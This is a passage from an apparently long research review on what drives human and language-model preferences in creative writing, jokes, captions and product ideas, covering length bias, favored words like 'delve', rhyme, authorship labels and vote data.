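Marco and colleagues call the first group surface-focused and the second holistic. But the second group's choices also correlated with surface features, such as varied sentence lengths and metaphors, which an editor can change without changing the plot. The groups differed in which features of the writing predicted their choices, and both may have cared about ideas that the 17 measurements did not cover.

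### Blind comparisons of human and machine writing

Marco and colleagues wanted to explain why earlier comparisons of human and machine writing had disagreed. In 2024, Porter and Machery reported that lay readers rated machine-written poems above poems by famous authors, including Shakespeare. That same year, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave literary experts 12 stories from The New Yorker and 36 machine-written stories based on the same plots. The experts judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, and the human stories passed far more of them.

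The stories from Chakrabarty's study are one of the five collections. The table shows how often readers preferred the machine's text for four of the collections, and the fifth contains 1,056 stories rated by crowdworkers.

| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Authors of ordinary film synopses | A small model trained for the task | 57.6% |
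| 10 creative writing students | Writing students | 12 models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | New Yorker authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

According to Marco and colleagues, machine texts win when they have the features that a given group of readers values. The small model's synopses were fluent and easy to read, and mostly resembled the human ones that the business students liked. GPT-4's synopses differed from Pron's in mood and rhythm, two features that helped predict the experts' choices. This could also explain Porter and Machery's result if the machine's poems were easier to follow than the famous ones, but none of the five collections contains poetry.

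The business students' preference was also not clearly about creativity. Their total scores included readability and attractiveness, and the human synopses scored slightly higher on creativity itself. Some students also saw labels, not all of them true, attributing each text to a person or a machine.

The main difficulty is that experts and lay readers judged different texts. The critics compared GPT-4 with Pron, while the business students read the small model's synopses. As the table shows, the human-written stories the experts judged came from accomplished professionals, while the human-written synopses the students read came mostly from film databases. The critics' low figures could reflect their expertise, the quality of the human writing or both.

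The two groups of readers may have emerged partly because they read different stories. A feature can predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts that the reader saw. If human and machine stories in one collection differ sharply in mood, mood will appear important for everyone who read that collection. To separate the effect of readers' tastes from the effect of the stories they read, researchers would need lay readers and experts to judge the same stories.

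The results also depend on which models were tested. The writing students each read stories about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They preferred the machine's story in only 23% of comparisons, but that figure combines 12 models of very uneven ability. GPT-4 had the highest average scores and beat the human writers on most qualities, though the humans scored higher on humor and originality. None of the machine texts in the five collections came from a later generation of models than GPT-4's, so the percentages reflect readers' opinions of early models.

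### Sentence length in stories by newer models

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares newer models with one another instead of with people. It uses 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words, with both stories in a pair written from the same premise. Forty pairs match GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and the other 20 match DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a task before answering. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments judged every pair without knowing which model had written which story.

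Readers chose GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's about 61% of the time, and R1's over V3's 43% of the time. Across all 60 pairs, the longer the reasoning model's (GPT-5's or R1's) average sentence was relative to its rival's, the smaller the share of readers who chose its story tended to be (correlation −0.59). Within the GPT pairs alone, the correlation was −0.55. The researchers found no link in the DeepSeek pairs, where the two models wrote sentences of nearly equal length.

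The correlation of −0.59 is probably too strong. The readers barely agreed on which story they preferred overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.038. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of seven such readers has a reliability of about 0.22. No measured feature of the stories should correlate with that average much more strongly than 0.47, the square root of 0.22. Either chance inflated the correlation or the readers agreed somewhat more than alpha suggests.

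The direction is also the opposite of what the other studies suggest. In Luchini and colleagues' five-sentence stories, more words generally meant longer sentences and higher scores, and the business students favored synopses with longer sentences. In each case, sentence length may be a proxy for something else. GPT-5's stories differ from GPT-4o's in many ways besides their shorter sentences, and readers may have chosen them for any of those differences.

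Predictable wording does not explain readers' choices either. The researchers measured how predictable each story was to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Readers tended to prefer GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's more predictable ones, but they leaned slightly toward V3's stories over R1's less predictable ones.

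## Experiments that change the wording and keep the idea

If researchers randomly assign raters different wordings of the same idea and change nothing else, any reliable difference in the ratings comes from the wording. In such experiments, padding made product ideas seem slightly more creative, and people usually picked a rhyming punchline over one that didn't rhyme.

### Longer descriptions of the same product

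Kornish and Jones first checked whether length correlated with creativity ratings in 2,742 product ideas that people had already written. The ideas came in nine sets, on subjects such as cake frosting, insurance and health apps. Longer descriptions tended to get higher creativity ratings in every set, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.46 and an overall estimate of 0.34. Length correlated more weakly with purchase intent (raters' willingness to buy the product), at 0.14 overall. Ratings also seemed to rise more slowly as descriptions got longer, though few if any descriptions were so long that more words went with lower ratings.

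Their first experiment took 29 student ideas, including the plastic storage box, and compared the original version of each with the padded version and the one with unsurprising details. About 150 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each rated all 29 ideas but saw only one version of each idea. Padding raised the average creativity rating by 0.10 points, and details raised it by 0.17. The gap between the padded and detailed versions was small enough to be due to chance.

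A second experiment used another 29 ideas and changed their length much more. The long versions were between two and almost five times the original length. The short ones kept only the name of the object and its main feature, in about 30 characters. For example, the storage box might become "plastic box with slots for shelves". The long versions averaged 3.47 for creativity, the originals 3.30 and the short versions 2.70.

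The table shows how each change moved the average ratings. It includes a later repeat of the padding experiment.

| Change to the original description | Creativity | Purchase intent |
|---|---|---|
| Padding without new information | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| The same padding, in the repeat | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Unsurprising details | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Two to five times the length, with repetition, details, uses and options | +0.17 | +0.14 |
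| Cut to about 30 characters | −0.59 | −0.19 |

The largest effect in the table is the weakest evidence of bias, because a 30-character description omits details that a rater could fairly reward, and the longest versions added uses and options that the originals lacked. The two padding results are better evidence because those rewrites added the least information. Both effects are small, and the first was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the repeat gave nearly the same figure.

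Padding left purchase intent unchanged, so it did not simply make raters like everything about a product more. It also had no clear effect on how different raters thought each idea was from products already on the market, raising those ratings by a statistically insignificant 0.07 points.

Kornish and Jones then tested another explanation, based on Toubia and Netzer's finding that an idea seems more creative when its mix of closely and distantly associated words resembles the typical mix for its subject. Long descriptions tend to have a more typical mix because they contain many pairs of words, whereas "Cookie dough", the full text of one frosting idea, contains only one. Length might therefore matter only because it makes the mix more typical.

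Kornish and Jones tried to separate the effects of length and word choice by writing four versions of each of 25 ideas for health apps. Two were short and two were long, and at each length one version had a more typical mixture of words than the other. Increasing the length by one standard deviation raised the creativity rating by about 0.14 points. Moving one standard deviation away from the typical mixture lowered it by only 0.035 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the versions themselves and knew what they hoped to find. The long versions may therefore have been better in ways they did not intend.

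### Why padding seems creative

In the repeat of the padding experiment, raters also judged how complex each idea was and how easy its description was to read. They rated the padded versions as slightly more complex and slightly harder to read, by 1.25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Using a mediation analysis, Kornish and Jones estimated that slightly more than half of the effect of description length on creativity ratings passed through perceived complexity. They calculated this indirect effect by multiplying the effect of length on complexity ratings by the association between complexity and creativity ratings with length held constant. Descriptions that were harder to read made ideas seem more complex, which raised creativity ratings, but reading difficulty had no separate effect on those ratings.

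The part of the effect that complexity didn't explain was not statistically significant, and Kornish and Jones conclude that they probably didn't miss another cause. That conclusion is too strong for an analysis of 58 descriptions, because the unexplained part was almost as large as the explained one. The same people also rated both creativity and complexity, so someone who found an idea creative may have called it complex for that reason. An experiment that varies only length can't rule this out.

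Three tests did not support the idea that inattentive raters, who judge dozens of ideas for a small payment, use length as a shortcut. Raters who finished quickly favored longer versions slightly more than slow raters did, but the difference was not significant. The preference did not grow as raters worked through the list. In a further experiment, people who rated 10 descriptions favored the longer versions about as much as people who rated 30.

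Kornish and Jones suggest instead that raters assume, as people ordinarily do in conversation, that others say as much as they need to and no more. A sentence about the durability of plastic then seems to be there for a reason, even to a rater who already knew about it. If this is right, hiring more careful raters would not remove the effect.

### Comparing ideas of similar length

Showing each rater ideas of similar length worked better. Kornish and Jones sorted 248 frosting ideas by length into eight groups of 31 and gave each rater one group. The correlation between length and creativity ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.31 when other raters saw random selections of the same ideas. Fewer short ideas scored below 3, and fewer long ones scored above 4.

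The raters evidently judged each idea against the others in front of them. This is why grouping works, but it can also hide real differences. If the long frosting ideas were actually better, raters who saw only long ideas would have held them to a higher standard, and the long ideas would have lost an advantage they deserved. Kornish and Jones accept that the new ratings are not proven more accurate just because the correlation disappeared. Their case for grouping depends on the padding experiments, which show that at least part of the advantage is undeserved.

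They offer other remedies too. A company collecting ideas can set both a minimum and a maximum length, though some good ideas need few words. A researcher who already has the ratings can calculate the usual score for ideas of each length, then judge each idea by how far its score falls above or below that. Like grouping, this can deny long ideas some credit they deserve. Companies can also consider purchase intent, which was less sensitive to length, instead of choosing ideas on creativity ratings alone.

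Comparing responses of equal length is the equivalent of grouping for pairwise preferences, and it is also how to test whether raters favor particular words.

### Words that preference-trained models favor

Words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts after chatbots arrived. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, asked whether human raters might have taught the models to use them. In an exploratory experiment, 201 people in India chose between two ChatGPT-written versions of the same abstract, one with at least three of 21 such words and one with none.

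In the 607 usable choices, participants picked the plain version slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). They preferred the plain version when the other version used "delve" in its first sentence, and showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with machines. They also blame their method, which required ChatGPT to use particular words. This could make an abstract worse when a required word, such as "surpasses", didn't fit the research.

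Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by having a model generate the wording. They used two versions of a small model from Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruct version was trained further, including with direct preference optimization on human choices.

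Juzek and Ward gave the base and instruct versions the first half of the same 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them. They then compared how often each word appeared in the two sets of continuations, each more than two million words long. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the instruct version, "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4.

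Some of these percentages are unstable because the base version hardly used the words. It wrote "nuanced" only once or twice (0.6 uses per million). "Radar" also appears near the top, apparently because the instruct version stayed on topic when an abstract was about radar and the base version did not. Still, the general pattern extends beyond a few rare words. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

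The comparison cannot show that human preferences caused the change, because the instruct version had also been trained to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that no one has linked those kinds of training to overused words, and they ran an experiment to test whether people prefer those words.

The researchers gave each word a score equal to its percentage increase divided by 1,000, so each use of "nuanced" added about 8.3 points. The instruct version wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 keyword lists. The researchers removed abstracts shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, along with any that contained the best-known "AI words", then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring abstracts from the same list. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps, apart from a few substitutions to balance the lengths. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 105 words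 and the low-scoring ones 104.

Four hundred people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, each judged 20 of these pairs. Juzek and Ward recruited in these regions because technology companies often hire raters there. Across 4,039 usable choices, participants preferred the abstract with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. That is a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 0.10, which would matter for a model's writing only if training enlarged it.

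Even this small preference is less certain than the paper suggests. The main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the 4,039 choices as independent, when they came from 213 people and only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences among people and pairs, but its reported significance test compares 52.4% with zero, when the comparison should be with 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

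The pairs that included "nuanced" give further reason to doubt that raters simply like these words. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs, even though the gaps in score were much wider. Judging from the overall result, "nuanced" appeared in about eight of the 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and want more data, but the result resembles the earlier one for "delve". Raters may like a sophisticated-sounding word until they notice how often machines use it.

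The two abstracts in each pair also differed in many words at once. The model wrote each abstract separately from a list of keywords, so they could differ in sentence structure or even in the findings they described. Juzek and Ward inspected the pairs and saw no pattern of such differences, but differences too slight to notice could produce a preference of two or three percentage points.

Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the participants, most of them for failing attention checks, and consider this rate normal for online experiments. The exclusions may have made the results less representative of commercial rating. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use impressive words as a shortcut to judging quality, and the attention checks removed the people most likely to be hurrying. They also asked participants which scientific abstract they preferred overall, without asking about creativity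 or wit.

### Rhyme and ease of reading

Rhyme and alliteration had much larger effects on which jokes people chose. In *Are Jokes Funnier When They Rhyme or Alliterate?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2023) reported that people found jokes with either feature funnier than equivalent jokes without it, and attributed this to processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People seemed unaware that ease affects funniness. They predicted that a comedy performance would be funnier in a bustling venue, but found it funnier in a quiet one.

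Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process*, describes four experiments by one research team with 999 participants, mostly young students at American universities. In one experiment, participants completed fill-in-the-blank jokes by choosing the funnier of two punchlines with nearly the same meaning. They chose rhyming punchlines over plain ones 78.38% of the time, and alliterating punchlines over plain ones 74.53% of the time.

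A forced choice can produce a lopsided vote even when two punchlines with the same meaning are almost equally funny, so these percentages do not mean that sound makes a joke several times funnier. When participants rated nicknames on a scale from 0 to 6, those that alliterated with the person's name averaged 2.22 and the others 1.90.

In the nickname experiments, alliterating nicknames were easier to process and seemed more fitting, and together these two qualities statistically accounted for the difference in funniness. The alliterating nicknames did not seem any less insulting. Kara-Yakoubian reports no evidence that alliteration made the insults feel harmless, as it might have under the theory that people laugh at things that are both wrong and harmless.

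It is harder to decide whether a preference for rhyme is a bias than whether a preference for padding is. Rhyme is a surface feature, but finding a rhyming punchline is part of writing a joke, and a listener may reasonably reward it. Fading a picture is a clearer test because it adds nothing to the joke. When Gorenz and Schwarz made internet memes harder to see by changing their exposure and color, the memes' funniness ratings fell by an average of 0.65 points on the same scale.

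*That's Punny! A Study of the Impact of Processing Fluency on Humour* found the opposite. Participants rated puns as funnier in a less clear font without a picture than in a clearer font with one. The researchers suggest that a joke can be too easy to process. But the experiment changed the font and the picture together, and a picture may give away a pun before the reader has worked it out.

Difficulty can also count in favor of a product idea, as it did indirectly in the padding experiment. Min (2022) tested this with more than 2,500 participants in the studies reported in *Interplay of consumer expectation and processing fluency in perception of product innovativeness*. Participants read expert reviews that led them to expect either an innovative or an ordinary product, then saw its details in type that was easy or hard to read. Hard-to-read type made the product seem more innovative to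 people who expected innovation, and less innovative to people who expected something ordinary. The effect appeared only when the expectation came from a credible outside source or when participants were not thinking hard about the product.

Min's result could explain why ease of reading seems to help jokes but not product ideas. A reader who expects novelty may take effort as a sign of it, while someone who struggles with a joke may miss the point. Spelling also affects ease of reading. In *An Explainable AI Analysis of Automated Creativity Scoring Models*, Geniblazo and Laverghetta (2026) found that four automated scorers gave correctly spelled words more credit than misspelled ones, though this is only indirect evidence about human raters.

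None of these humor experiments made a joke longer while keeping its point, so the padding results may not apply to wit, which people admire partly for its brevity.

### Who readers think wrote the text

Readers can also judge identical words differently because of a label. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used *Exercises in Style*, by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Each of the 556 participants judged five styles, choosing between Wright's translation and GPT-4's version.

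One group of participants saw no authorship labels, another saw correct labels, and another saw reversed labels. The table shows how often people and 13 language models doing the same task chose GPT-4's text.

| Labels | People chose GPT-4's text | Models chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, even though the texts stayed the same. Without labels, GPT-4's text had led by only about 55% to 45%. When preferences were this close, readers' beliefs about the author affected their choices more than the average difference between the texts did. Reversing the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 points, about two and a half times as much as it changed people's.

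The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some people may have been deferring to a famous writer instead of favoring humans in general. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those labels only on models. The task was also narrower than judging creativity, because participants chose the text that better matched a given style.

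The models had to explain their choices, and the reasons they gave often changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version uses heavy phonetic spelling, while GPT-4's relies mostly on slang. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials, and one described it as "standard English with occasional slang". With the labels reversed, they chose it in 35 of 39, and the same model called it "more natural and less forced". People's choices for this style shifted by only 11.6 points.

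In a second experiment, 14 models compared texts that all 14 had written with Wright's translation. Reversing the labels changed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. When a model discussed vocabulary in both of its explanations, it switched which text it favored on vocabulary about 30% of the time. Models switched only 9% of the time on clarity and 13% on novelty. They wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may justify the choices without describing what caused them.

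People who rate chat replies usually see no authorship labels, but they may guess whether a machine wrote the text. This could be why "delve" and perhaps "nuanced" put readers off. A word that makes a text look machine-written may lower its rating in the same way as a label saying so.

People resisted the labels in one case where they could check the text against a rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e". Wright's translation does too, but GPT-4's version breaks the rule nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human-written. Among the models, that false label raised the choice of GPT-4's version from 11 of 38 to 23 of 36, and one model praised the text for successfully leaving out the letter.

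## What voters and editors choose among jokes, captions and stories

Voters on a humor forum and editors at a magazine choose among texts that people wrote to be read, rather than texts researchers prepared for an experiment. They also leave records of far more choices than an experiment could collect. These records show what winning texts have in common, but rarely whether the wording made them win, because a winning caption usually has a different idea from the losing one and may also have reached more readers.

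Most of the features that researchers look for are based on two theories of humor. Incongruity theory holds that people laugh when something breaks their expectations. *Inside Jokes* (Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff, 2015) calls it the dominant theory but says that nobody has defined incongruity precisely enough to detect it in a given situation. Benign violation theory, which Warren and colleagues use to explain amusement, adds that the broken expectation must seem harmless. A program can't measure incongruity or harmlessness directly, so researchers use rough stand-ins, such as how unpredictable the words are, where the joke falls in the sentence, and whether the mood is positive or negative.

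### The same joke in different words

Each week The New Yorker publishes a cartoon without a caption, and about 5,000 readers suggest one. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. Separately, members of the public rate the submissions as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a caption can have from a few dozen to a few thousand ratings.

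Some captions get many more ratings than others, partly because the rating system shows promising captions more often. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) describes earlier work that framed the contest as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries many slot machines and favors those that pay out. This approach is an efficient way to find the best caption, but a caption that starts badly gets few further ratings, so its average stays unreliable.

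Because thousands of people respond to the same picture, many of them make the same joke. One cartoon shows a salesman trying to sell a creature that is part car and part animal, and 1,096 people sent in a joke about it being a "hybrid". Shahaf and colleagues used this repetition to compare different wordings of the same joke. They took the three most common jokes for each of 10 cartoons and selected 10 captions for each joke, half 5 or 6 words long and half 9 or 10. Crowdworkers sorted five captions at a time from funniest to least funny. The researchers kept pairs of captions of similar length when at least 80% of the workers agreed on which was funnier. They then repeated the procedure with captions that made different jokes.

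The table shows how often the funnier caption of a pair had the higher value on each measure. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Measure | Same joke | Different jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | 57% | 52% (not significant) |
| Positive mood | 61% | 49% (not significant) |
| Unpredictability of single words | 45% | 48% (not significant) |
| Unpredictability of four-word sequences | 46% | 52% |
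| Proper names | 48% (not significant) | 35% |

When the joke was the same, crowdworkers preferred simpler and more predictable wording. The funnier caption also more often had the joke in its last quarter (55%) and less often in its second quarter (42%). This fits the experiments in which jokes seemed funnier when they were easier to process. However, the captions had different authors, and someone who writes simply may also have better timing. The sample is also smaller than the 754 pairs the paper reports. The 30 groups of 10 captions contain only 600 pairs of similar length, so some pairs were probably counted twice.

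Names mattered most when the captions being compared told different jokes. One caption, for a cartoon of an office with a stairway to heaven, was about Florenz Ziegfeld having gone to heaven. Shahaf and colleagues suspect that names like his put readers off because not everyone recognizes them. But a name is often the whole joke, so this preference is as much about ideas as wording.

The funnier captions also had fewer words that the software identified as the joke. Some had none. For example, a remark that the gas mileage is incredible is funny only beside the picture of the animal car. This result is less certain than the one for names because the paper is inconsistent about whether a low or a high score marks a distinctive word.

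Neither comparison tested the effect of length, because the researchers had matched the captions by length. They also trained a program on the workers' choices and used it to rank all the captions. Many of the lowest-ranked captions were 15 to 42 words long, but the program had been trained on captions of 5 to 10 words, so its rankings of long ones are extrapolations. Humor researchers at the University of Colorado, who had also studied the contest, advised keeping captions short and avoiding excessive punctuation, according to a summary by WNYC Studios.

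### Originality, and where editors and crowd part

Unusual captions did badly in *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015), which ranked the captions for 50 cartoons by more than a dozen simple methods, such as picking the caption with the rarest words, the one most typical of all the submissions, or the most negative one. Crowdworkers then compared the methods' choices in pairs, with seven people judging each pair. A method's score is the average number of votes for its caption minus the number against.

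Captions with the rarest words scored −3.24, and captions from small groups of similar jokes scored −2.85. Captions chosen by one of the methods for finding a typical caption scored 0.59. The caption with the rarest words among 5,000 may be hard to understand, whatever its idea, so its low score is weak evidence that the crowd dislikes originality.

The positive scores are also hard to interpret because each caption's score depends on the captions it was compared with. The study had no randomly chosen captions, and it included very unpopular ones that raised the scores of the others. Captions that two websites had collected for being unfunny scored −0.09, which is about average. Radev and colleagues conclude that negative captions are funnier, but the most negative captions (0.70) and the most positive (0.46) both scored above average. Shahaf and colleagues found the opposite tendency among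 captions that made the same joke, so the two studies leave the effect of mood unsettled.

The three captions the magazine's editors selected scored highest, at 1.78, 1.54 and 0.89, so crowdworkers and editors agree to some extent about the best captions. Shahaf and colleagues' program, trained only on data from crowdworkers, placed 37% of the editors' shortlisted captions in its top 10%. Zhou and colleagues tested five caption experts, and Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, matched the crowd's ranking most often.

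Crowdworkers and editors may differ on puns. Crowdworkers often mentioned puns or wordplay when explaining their choices, whereas the contest winner Patrick House advised entrants to avoid puns and write jokes about what the characters are thinking. The editors also don't always choose the wording that the crowd's habits would predict. They shortlisted "The last guy got flushed", which the program ranked 248th, well below "They flushed the last guy" at 85th.

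*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared finalists from 227 contests with captions that the public had rated highly but the editors had passed over. A classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen finalist above a randomly chosen passed-over caption, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier was detecting curly quotation marks, which the magazine's website uses and the public's entries do not. After the researchers made the formatting uniform, a classifier based on words reached only 0.546, so vocabulary was a weak predictor of which popular captions the editors would pick.

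Punctuation is misleading in the same way. Only 1.6% of finalists ended with an exclamation mark, compared with 12% of the other captions. Exclamation marks may hurt an entrant's chances, but editors also tidy the punctuation of captions they publish, so the size of the effect can't be measured from the finalists.

### Funny words

Some words seem funny without any joke around them. In 2018, Tomas Engelthaler and Thomas Hills published ratings of 4,997 English words by 821 people, on a scale from 1 (humorless) to 5 (humorous). Chris Westbury and Geoff Hollis analyzed these ratings in 2019 and found that words seemed funnier when they were rare or had improbable combinations of letters or sounds. Words connected with insults, sex or bodily functions also tended to score high.

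People preferred rare words when judging words on their own, but in the caption studies, predictable wording did better for the same joke. A word on its own can amuse people only through its sound, spelling and associations. In a caption, an odd word may distract from the joke or make it harder to follow.

### Features that carry over between audiences

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, asked whether one audience's preferences predict another's. They used three collections of paired jokes. The first came from Reddit, where votes decided which joke won. Paid assessors had judged the second for an earlier project. The third held 2,543 comparisons of machine-written one-liners from the website Humor Arena.

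A language model read each training pair and wrote 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the two jokes differed. Software grouped several thousand descriptions by meaning and removed small groups and duplicates, which left 17 features. Some features describe a joke's wording, such as economy of words or natural dialogue. Others describe its construction, such as a clear punchline or subverted expectation, or its subject, such as dark humor.

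A language model then scored which joke in each pair better fitted each feature. In one example, the first joke is an exchange with someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets their order, and the second is a pun on "irrational". The model gave the first joke the point for natural dialogue and the second the point for wordplay. A regression weighted the 17 scores to predict people's choices. The table shows how often its predictions were correct for pairs that were not used to fit it.

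| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The regression trained on Reddit votes did best on Reddit and was almost useless on other data. Yet the one trained on assessors' judgments did better on Reddit than on the jokes the assessors had judged. Reddit's voters evidently share some of the assessors' tastes, but their votes also reflect something that doesn't carry over to other data. It could be a style of joke particular to Reddit, or something about the votes that has little to do with humor.

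Tikhonov and Ivanov found that a clear punchline and subverted expectations remained predictors in the regressions for all three collections, while other features mattered in only one community. This is the best evidence here that a recognizable punchline is associated with winning across audiences. However, the paper doesn't report the effect size, and a language model that finds a joke funny may also be more likely to call its punchline clear.

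A language model asked only which joke was better matched people's choices 41%, 32% and 37% of the time, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing its choices on the assessors' jokes, where it scored 32%, would have given 68%, more than the trained regression achieved. Perhaps the scoring counted ties or unusable answers as mistakes. Either way, these figures are poor evidence that models can't predict what people find funny.

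### Choosing a punchline from ten cards

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a prompt with a punchline card, often an offensive one. Ofer and Shahaf (2022), in *Cards Against AI*, collected 300,000 online games and trained programs to predict the winning jokes. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, report that those programs relied mostly on the punchline card and predicted the winner correctly about 20% of the time.

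In one card-game dataset, players chose the funniest of ten cards, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. Choosing the card that had won most often in other rounds, without looking at the prompt, was right 19.1% of the time. A program that also used the prompt was right only 19.8% of the time. Some cards apparently do well with almost any prompt, although a better program might predict winners better from how well the card fits the prompt.

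Fettach and colleagues then gave 4,947 of these rounds to five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time, for a total of 9,894 rounds per model. The models chose the player's card 13% to 18% of the time. Any two models chose the same card 21% to 45% of the time.

The researchers infer that the models share a sense of humor that differs from people's. The comparison is uneven, though, because the data contain only one player's choice per round, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. If players choose card *i* with probability *p_i*, two players agree with probability

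Σ p_i²

The chance that two people agree can't be larger than the biggest *p_i*, which is how often a guesser who always picked the most popular card would be right. If the 19.8% above is close to the best possible, two people would agree at most about a fifth of the time. The models' poor match with people may therefore mostly reflect how much people differ from one another.

There is better evidence that the models and people chose different kinds of cards. For every model except GPT-5.2, 31% to 40% of the cards chosen were about the body, compared with 21% for people. All five models picked cards about politics or identity less often than people did. They also favored certain positions in the list, such as the third card for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the last for Grok 4. For those two models and Gemini 3 Flash, a formula that used only the cards' topics and positions predicted the choice in more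 than a third of rounds. People may also favor certain positions, but the game's records don't include where each card appeared.

### What votes measure besides quality

On most websites, a post that gets early votes moves up the page, where more people see it and can vote for it, so small differences in timing can grow into large differences in score. Spangher and colleagues measured how much circumstances like these matter for links to news stories. They tried to tell links scoring in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter using only the time of posting, the post's age, the forum, the linked website and how often the poster had posted. Without the headline, the AUC was 0.844. After they balanced the two groups on these circumstances, the AUC fell to 0.508.

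A post's popularity can also change its text. People who post successful jokes on Reddit sometimes add a line thanking readers for an award, and a program trained on the finished posts would learn to associate thanks with funnier jokes. Spangher and colleagues removed such lines. They also found that many low-scoring "stories" on a fiction forum were notices that a moderator had removed a post.

Topic is harder to separate from quality. On that forum, r/WritingPrompts, people write stories in response to a prompt, and a popular prompt brings readers to all of its stories. Among stories that shared a prompt, knowing the prompt removed 48% of the uncertainty about whether a story had scored at least 10 points. This is weak evidence of the prompt's influence, because these prompts had only 2.6 stories each on average. If every prompt had two stories and the votes were random, the figure would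 be 50%, because half the pairs would have the same result by chance.

Successful stories on the forum were also 1.3 times as long as the others. Readers may not have rewarded length itself, since a popular prompt may also inspire longer stories. The researchers removed this difference by selecting equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful stories at each length. They matched the jokes for length too, so their main results can't show whether voters reward length.

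### How much of a preference people can put into words

These findings come from CreativePreferences, a collection of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments in seven fields, from mathematics to humor. Only 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, and the rest come from totals of votes and other reactions. Spangher and colleagues call the judgments "found" because no one asked people to make them for research. The judgments include moderators' removals, prizes, editors' selections and readers' votes.

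The researchers divided the predictable factors in these choices into three parts. The first is numbers a program can compute from the text. The second is qualities someone can describe in words, such as whether a joke misdirects the reader before a justified reveal. The third is whatever else a model can learn from examples of winners and losers. The three parts don't include random variation or personal taste.

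Several methods searched the data for criteria, with language models proposing many of them. The researchers wrote each one both as a program and as a description, which a language model used to score the texts. For story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that further searching would bring it to only 0.668. They compared this with a full model, which learned from the texts themselves as well as the scores. The describable share of the predictable signal is

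(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

The full model could also rely on accidents of the data, so the researchers looked for spurious criteria, which predict votes without reflecting quality. They scrambled the word order to see whether a criterion still predicted votes, since a real measure of misdirection, for example, should fail on scrambled jokes. They also checked whether it still predicted votes among texts of the same period, topic or length. Finally, they had a language model judge whether the criterion concerned the quality of the work or how the data was collected.

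To test this procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote a criterion that detected the mark but presented it as a point of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". This false criterion passed the scrambling test, because shuffling moved the mark away from the end of the joke and the criterion stopped working, as a genuine one should. Other checks caught it, and its AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.50 when the researchers compared only jokes with the mark or only jokes without it.

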